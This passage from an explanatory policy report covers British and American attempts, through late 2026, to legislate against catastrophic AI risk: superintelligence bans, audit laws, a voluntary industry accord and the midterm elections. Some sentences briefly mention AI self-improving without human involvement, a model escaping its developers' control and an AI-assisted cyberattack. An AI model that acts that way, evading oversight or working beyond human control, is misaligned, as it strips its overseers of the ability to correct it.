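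The AI industry also has far better access to British ministers than ControlAI does. Between late 2024 and late 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and ControlAI mainly targets ordinary members of parliament, so the counts aren't directly comparable. The gap still matters because ministers decide most of what becomes law.

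When Burnham warned MPs of losing control of AI, the reasons he gave came from the government's AI Security Institute, AI company heads and recent events, not from ControlAI. The institute had written that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which was bringing self-improvement without human involvement much closer. He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier, and he mentioned evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office before Burnham took over in July, and its signatories may have made the subject easier to raise.

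## From public support to law

When Burnham warned MPs about AI on 30 November, he announced a Cabinet committee and a plan for an international agreement, but no bill. By 5 December 2026, neither Britain nor the United States had passed a national law to ban building superintelligence or otherwise prevent extinction.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Binding? | Could it stop a dangerous project? |
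|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Superintelligence Bill (UK) | Before Parliament without government support | If passed | Yes, in Britain |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | In committee in both chambers | If passed | Yes |
| Klobuchar, Thune and Cruz's proposal (US) | No agreed text | If passed | Perhaps, by blocking a release |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | In the House, under revision | If passed | Yes, in an emergency |
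| California's law on AI auditors | Signed on 9 September | Yes | It sets rules for audits |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September | No | No |
| Manchester Compact (G20) | Planned for November 2027 | Undecided | Undecided |

### Two bills to ban superintelligence

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British bill, which Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind amendment NC12, introduced on 8 September. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

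Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the bill relies on earlier signs. Ministers would track who uses large amounts of computing power. Developers would have to take precautions against improving their models' ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology such as weapons. The bill would ban automated AI research outright, although leading companies already use AI to help build their next models. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards superintelligence could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

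These rules would affect much more than superintelligence. If a developer's work materially improved one of the four skills, a court would presume a substantial risk. A company whose new model was better at breaking into computers on its own might have to defend its precautions in court, even if the model was far from able to defeat an army.

The bill has little chance of becoming law. Stan reports that Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives ordinary MPs a few minutes in the chamber to argue for legislation. According to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), bills without government backing are usually a way to raise awareness. The Commons deals with most of them on a few Fridays, and once the time for debate runs out, a bill can advance only if no member objects. Hansard's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) records members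 calling out "Object" to one bill after another. The second reading of Sobel's bill was due on Friday 13 November, and there is no sign that it got any further. An earlier private member's bill on AI had its first reading in the House of Lords in March 2025, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no papers from any later stage.

The government told reporters that a ban wasn't the right approach, but that it was exploring narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Its earlier priorities had been innovation and growth. Early in the year a minister promised the Lords that any AI law would avoid "stifling innovation" (Hansard (2026)), and in July the government answered a question about AI legislation by pointing to a "regulation for growth" bill (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*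 (2026)). Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

Sobel has argued that the bill will force the government to face the threat. In September more than 70 MPs and peers sent Burnham a letter asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement, Stan reports. Burnham moved toward the second request in November, when he promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims for his proposed Manchester Compact: people can step in when AI goes wrong, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good. The compact contains no ban, and leaders would not sign it until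 a summit in November 2027, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

The letter may have helped, but other explanations are at least as plausible. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a commentator who thinks it took the cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry and the AI Security Institute's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised". Burnham may also have needed a theme for the G20, which he is about to chair.

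The American ban has a more powerful sponsor but is equally unlikely to pass. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar followed in the House a day later. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause work on any AI system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the threshold PauseAI proposes, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place (The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Individuals could face 20 years in prison, and a court could force a company to dissolve.

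The bill's sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between their first summary and the bill's introduction. The summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The sponsors' later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The earlier wording might have applied to models already on sale.

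Sanders gives extinction as a reason for the bill, calling AI "an existential threat to humanity" in the press release. Who persuaded him is less clear. MeriTalk reports that his office pointed to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and to companies' unkept promises to pause if their technology became unsafe. Employees of AI companies, including an OpenAI safety researcher, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans (Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*), but this doesn't show that it influenced Sanders's bill.

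### Narrower federal bills

The proposal with the best-placed sponsors never became a bill that both parties could support. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, negotiated with two Republicans, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, over a "duty of care" requiring developers to take reasonable precautions against catastrophe. The commerce secretary could ask for proof of compliance and send government auditors to test a company's products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The government might also have been able to block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge by the company in court.

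This would have addressed only some of the dangers raised in extinction warnings. Cruz described the aim as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", as quoted in CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. That is mainly a concern about people misusing AI. Blocking a model's release wouldn't solve the problem if the model had already escaped its developers' control.

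The September warnings seemed to speed up work on a bill that Thune had already promised in July. Two days after Coxon resigned, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill within a week. Six days later, the chance of action before the midterm elections was essentially gone, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said that the parties hadn't agreed on the text and that he was frustrated (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November he was hoping for common ground in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

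In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer. It would require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a project that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Obernolte had said two years earlier that more lawmakers were questioning the danger, so sponsoring this bill is a real change for him. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who had said a law must address a specific danger, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with a Republican on 23 July, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would require companies to keep a way to shut down their systems. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack two days before. Lieu had probably started drafting earlier, but the hack was an example of the kind of specific danger he had said a law must address.

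### One state law and one accord

On 9 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law setting the first state rules on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, The Indian Express reports. The law is binding, but an audit can reveal a danger without stopping the project, and standards for auditors fall far short of the pause that many campaigners want.

Newsom signed it the day after Coxon resigned, but California's legislature must have passed it before the resignation, because it normally has to finish passing bills by 31 August in even-numbered years. The warnings could more plausibly have caused Newsom's order, a week or so later, for officials to put the law into effect sooner. Politics may also have played a part, since the Los Angeles Times notes that he is a potential presidential candidate and that other potential candidates were publishing AI plans in the same weeks.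 OpenAI announced its support at about the time Newsom signed, so it is unclear whether the law could have passed if OpenAI had opposed it.

The White House accord came three weeks after Coxon's posts. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and relies on internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. It is still unclear how government supervision would work or how much the companies would accept.

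Public pressure probably contributed to the accord, since Trump had called the extinction risk a hoax only 15 days before he signed it. But he had already taken this approach before the September warnings. In June he signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. No campaign group had asked for an accord like this one. Amodei had called for slowing AI development, which the accord doesn't do.

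Some advocates worry that warnings will produce voluntary commitments instead of laws. A president with six signatures on a voluntary accord can tell Congress that the problem is under control, and a company can take credit for signing and later change its mind. Such an accord also doesn't bind new competitors that haven't signed it. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits for all developers of the most advanced AI, told AP that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful.

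Supporters reply that an accord is a first step. Auditors get practice, companies get used to letting them in, and Congress can later require what has been shown to work. The accord does not rule out regulation. The Senate talks had already stopped by the morning of the signing, so the accord didn't cause them to stall, although the senators may have known it was coming.

However, the FRONTIER Act already included audits in July, and lawmakers were considering making them compulsory when the companies agreed to a voluntary version in the September accord. That makes the worry about substitution more convincing. The first-step view would gain support if Congress now passed an audit law with the companies' help. OpenAI said in September that it wanted mandatory national safety requirements, but the Hindustan Times reports that companies that welcome oversight in public have at times warned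 privately against rules they find too burdensome.

### Why majority support produces so little law

In polls, large majorities of Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, though research cited by Trippenbach and colleagues suggests that majorities often have little influence on issues that few people base their votes on. But they also note that campaigns on civil rights, climate and guns raised the importance of those issues and got them onto the political agenda, and that one historical study credits nearly 300 American interest groups with influencing policy since 1945. Historians are more likely to notice groups that succeeded than groups that failed, so these cases show that public pressure can work but not how often it does.

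The September warnings also came at a bad time. When Coxon resigned, the House had one week of sittings left before the elections and the Senate about three, according to CNA. Even a widely supported bill would have struggled to clear committee, pass both chambers and be signed by the president in that time. Ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to fast-track pending AI bills. Speaker Mike Johnson responded to the general demand for action by saying on television that AI legislation couldn't be rushed.

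Trump was a bigger obstacle. He wrote that the regulation AI companies were asking for would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and said that the government already had adequate powers. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI" at the United Nations. His main argument is that the US must stay ahead of China. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union.

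The argument about China is strongest against a pause that binds only American companies, and much weaker against safety tests or incident reports, which would take companies little time. Thune himself said that Congress could guard against the gravest threats without harming America's position in the race. He and Klobuchar still had no bill two weeks later, so competition with China can't fully explain the lack of legislation.

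Another reason is that people who support regulation want different rules. One dispute is whether a federal law should stop states from enforcing their own. Suppose that 70 of the 100 senators want a federal AI law, but 35 will vote only for one that overrides state laws and 35 only for one that leaves them alone. Neither version gets a majority, though a poll of the senators would find 70% in favour of regulation. The real positions are less tidy, but legislators do disagree about this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

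Lawmakers also disagree about who should write the rules. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a special committee on AI, telling WFTV, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything." Cruz said taking the subject away from existing committees made no sense. In the House, some incoming Democratic committee leaders wanted to protect their own powers and lobbied against a similar panel there.

The effect of industry money is less clear. Trippenbach and colleagues compare the AI super PACs with the cryptocurrency industry's successful political campaign. But in the 2026 elections, AI industry groups spent tens of millions of dollars mostly on one-sided races, and sometimes cancelled each other out, according to the Hindustan Times. Money given to a candidate who would win anyway doesn't change the result. It may buy goodwill or make other politicians nervous about becoming a target, but neither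 effect would show in the election results.

### What the midterms changed

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. From January, Johnson and Thune will no longer decide which bills reach a vote, but Trump can still veto them. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote indefinitely.

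| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

The last column assumes that every Democrat votes in favour, which is unlikely for a strict bill. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate. He doubts that one strong enough to be useful could survive a veto without another event as shocking as the Hugging Face hack or Coxon's resignation. Until then, he suggests holding hearings, passing measures that both parties support, and attaching AI rules to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill.

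Congress was already trying the last of these in December. Lau and colleagues report that after a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding restrictions on chip exports to the defence bill. That bill had to pass, and the restrictions fit the aim of beating China, whereas a pause conflicts with it.

Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing against the Republicans, so the election should not be treated as a vote on extinction. Voters also passed local measures to restrict data centres. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* attributes these mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. It reports that about 33 out of roughly 45 passed, while Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts more than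 40.

Some of the new members do want more. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan proposes to ban superintelligence and AI systems that design better AI systems. William Lawrence, also of Michigan, built his House campaign on opposition to data centres and called for a pause on AI development. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, will bring a plan for federal safety standards. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. Outside Congress, a new group called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign to halt work on the most advanced AI. The campaign has a budget of at least a million dollars and is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

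Purser told AP she was more optimistic about a federal law than a year earlier, because the public was more engaged and several states were passing their own laws. State laws bind companies while Congress debates, and companies that dislike following many different rules may come to prefer a single federal law. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments, so the number of such state laws will probably grow.
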